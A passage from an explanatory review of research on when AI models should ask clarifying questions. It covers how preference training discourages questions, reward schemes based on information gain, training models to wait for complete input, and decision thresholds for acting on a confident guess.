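This seems to be partly because training rewards an immediate answer. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model in two stages and tested it along the way. The first stage, imitating example conversations, had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding matched people's. The second, preference optimization, trains a model towards the replies that a judge preferred, and the match grew worse as this stage went on. In the preference data, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

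A judge who sees only the next reply has reason to prefer a guess to a question, because a correct guess looks like finished work and a question looks like none. Tests of ability add to the problem. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that confirmed it.

One remedy is to judge a reply by what follows it in the conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulates the user's answer to a clarifying question and the model's next reply, then compares the question with a direct answer. If both lead to what the user wanted, it ranks the direct answer higher, so the model is not rewarded for asking a needless question.

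Simply telling a model to ask more works poorly. When Shaikh and colleagues tried it, GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in emotional support rose from 11 to 42 per cent of turns, well above the human rate of 28, and its requests for clarification did not come where people made theirs. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They therefore reward two things separately. The model earns a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it is not. Each question also earns

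ln P(correct answer | with the user's reply) − ln P(correct answer | without it)

A question that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 1 scores 0.69, and one whose reply changes nothing scores 0. This score is close to the value of information, but it doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be.

Other training methods improve the decision to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to find more gaps in requests with fewer wasted questions. It completed more tasks as a result, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague or clear. Methods that asked equally often could differ considerably in how well they judged when to ask, so the rate of asking is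 a poor measure on its own.

Models can also learn to wait. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models that did badly when mathematics problems arrived in pieces. They first trained each model on examples that held back or asked until the problem was complete, but this made the models hold back too often. They then trained each model's final answers to match those it gave when it saw the whole problem at once. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. But the simulated users, like those of Laban and colleagues, kept supplying details until the problem was complete, and waiting works less well with a person who has already said all she means to say.

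### When it is better not to ask

Questions burden users, and they are hardest to justify when the answer would not change what the assistant does, when the assistant could look it up, or when the user could easily undo a mistake. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that users can't answer every question, and that extra questions can fill the model's context with irrelevant material. Someone who receives many needless questions may also start to answer carelessly, which makes the necessary questions less useful. An assistant should still ask before deleting a file if it would otherwise be guessing, because a wrong deletion matters more than a few seconds of the user's time.

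People may also not know what they want until they see an option. A client who asks for a company slogan may have no useful answer to "What tone would you like?", but she can tell at once which of three slogans she prefers. In such cases, the assistant can learn more by making an attempt than by asking, provided the attempt takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. That is true of writing a slogan but not of deleting files. The assistant also has to be able to drop its attempt. Since models tend to stick to their early answers, it may do better to restate everything the client has said and start again than to keep editing the slogan she rejected.

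Finally, a confident guess is often right, and then a question only causes delay. If asking lowers the score by 0.1, the assistant should act without asking once its confidence passes 0.95 when a mistake scores −1, or 0.983 when a mistake scores −5. This works only if the confidence is justified. Users sometimes state false things with confidence, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out, and this can mislead an assistant even when nothing seems to be missing from the request.

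Wrong beliefs about its users can also keep an assistant from asking when it should. The assistant that wrongly assumed every user knew it could see the screen was 90 per cent sure of a reading that was right only 26 per cent of the time. It would expect an answer to gain only 0.2, less than the 0.3 penalty for asking, so it wouldn't ask, even though a clear answer would gain 1.48.
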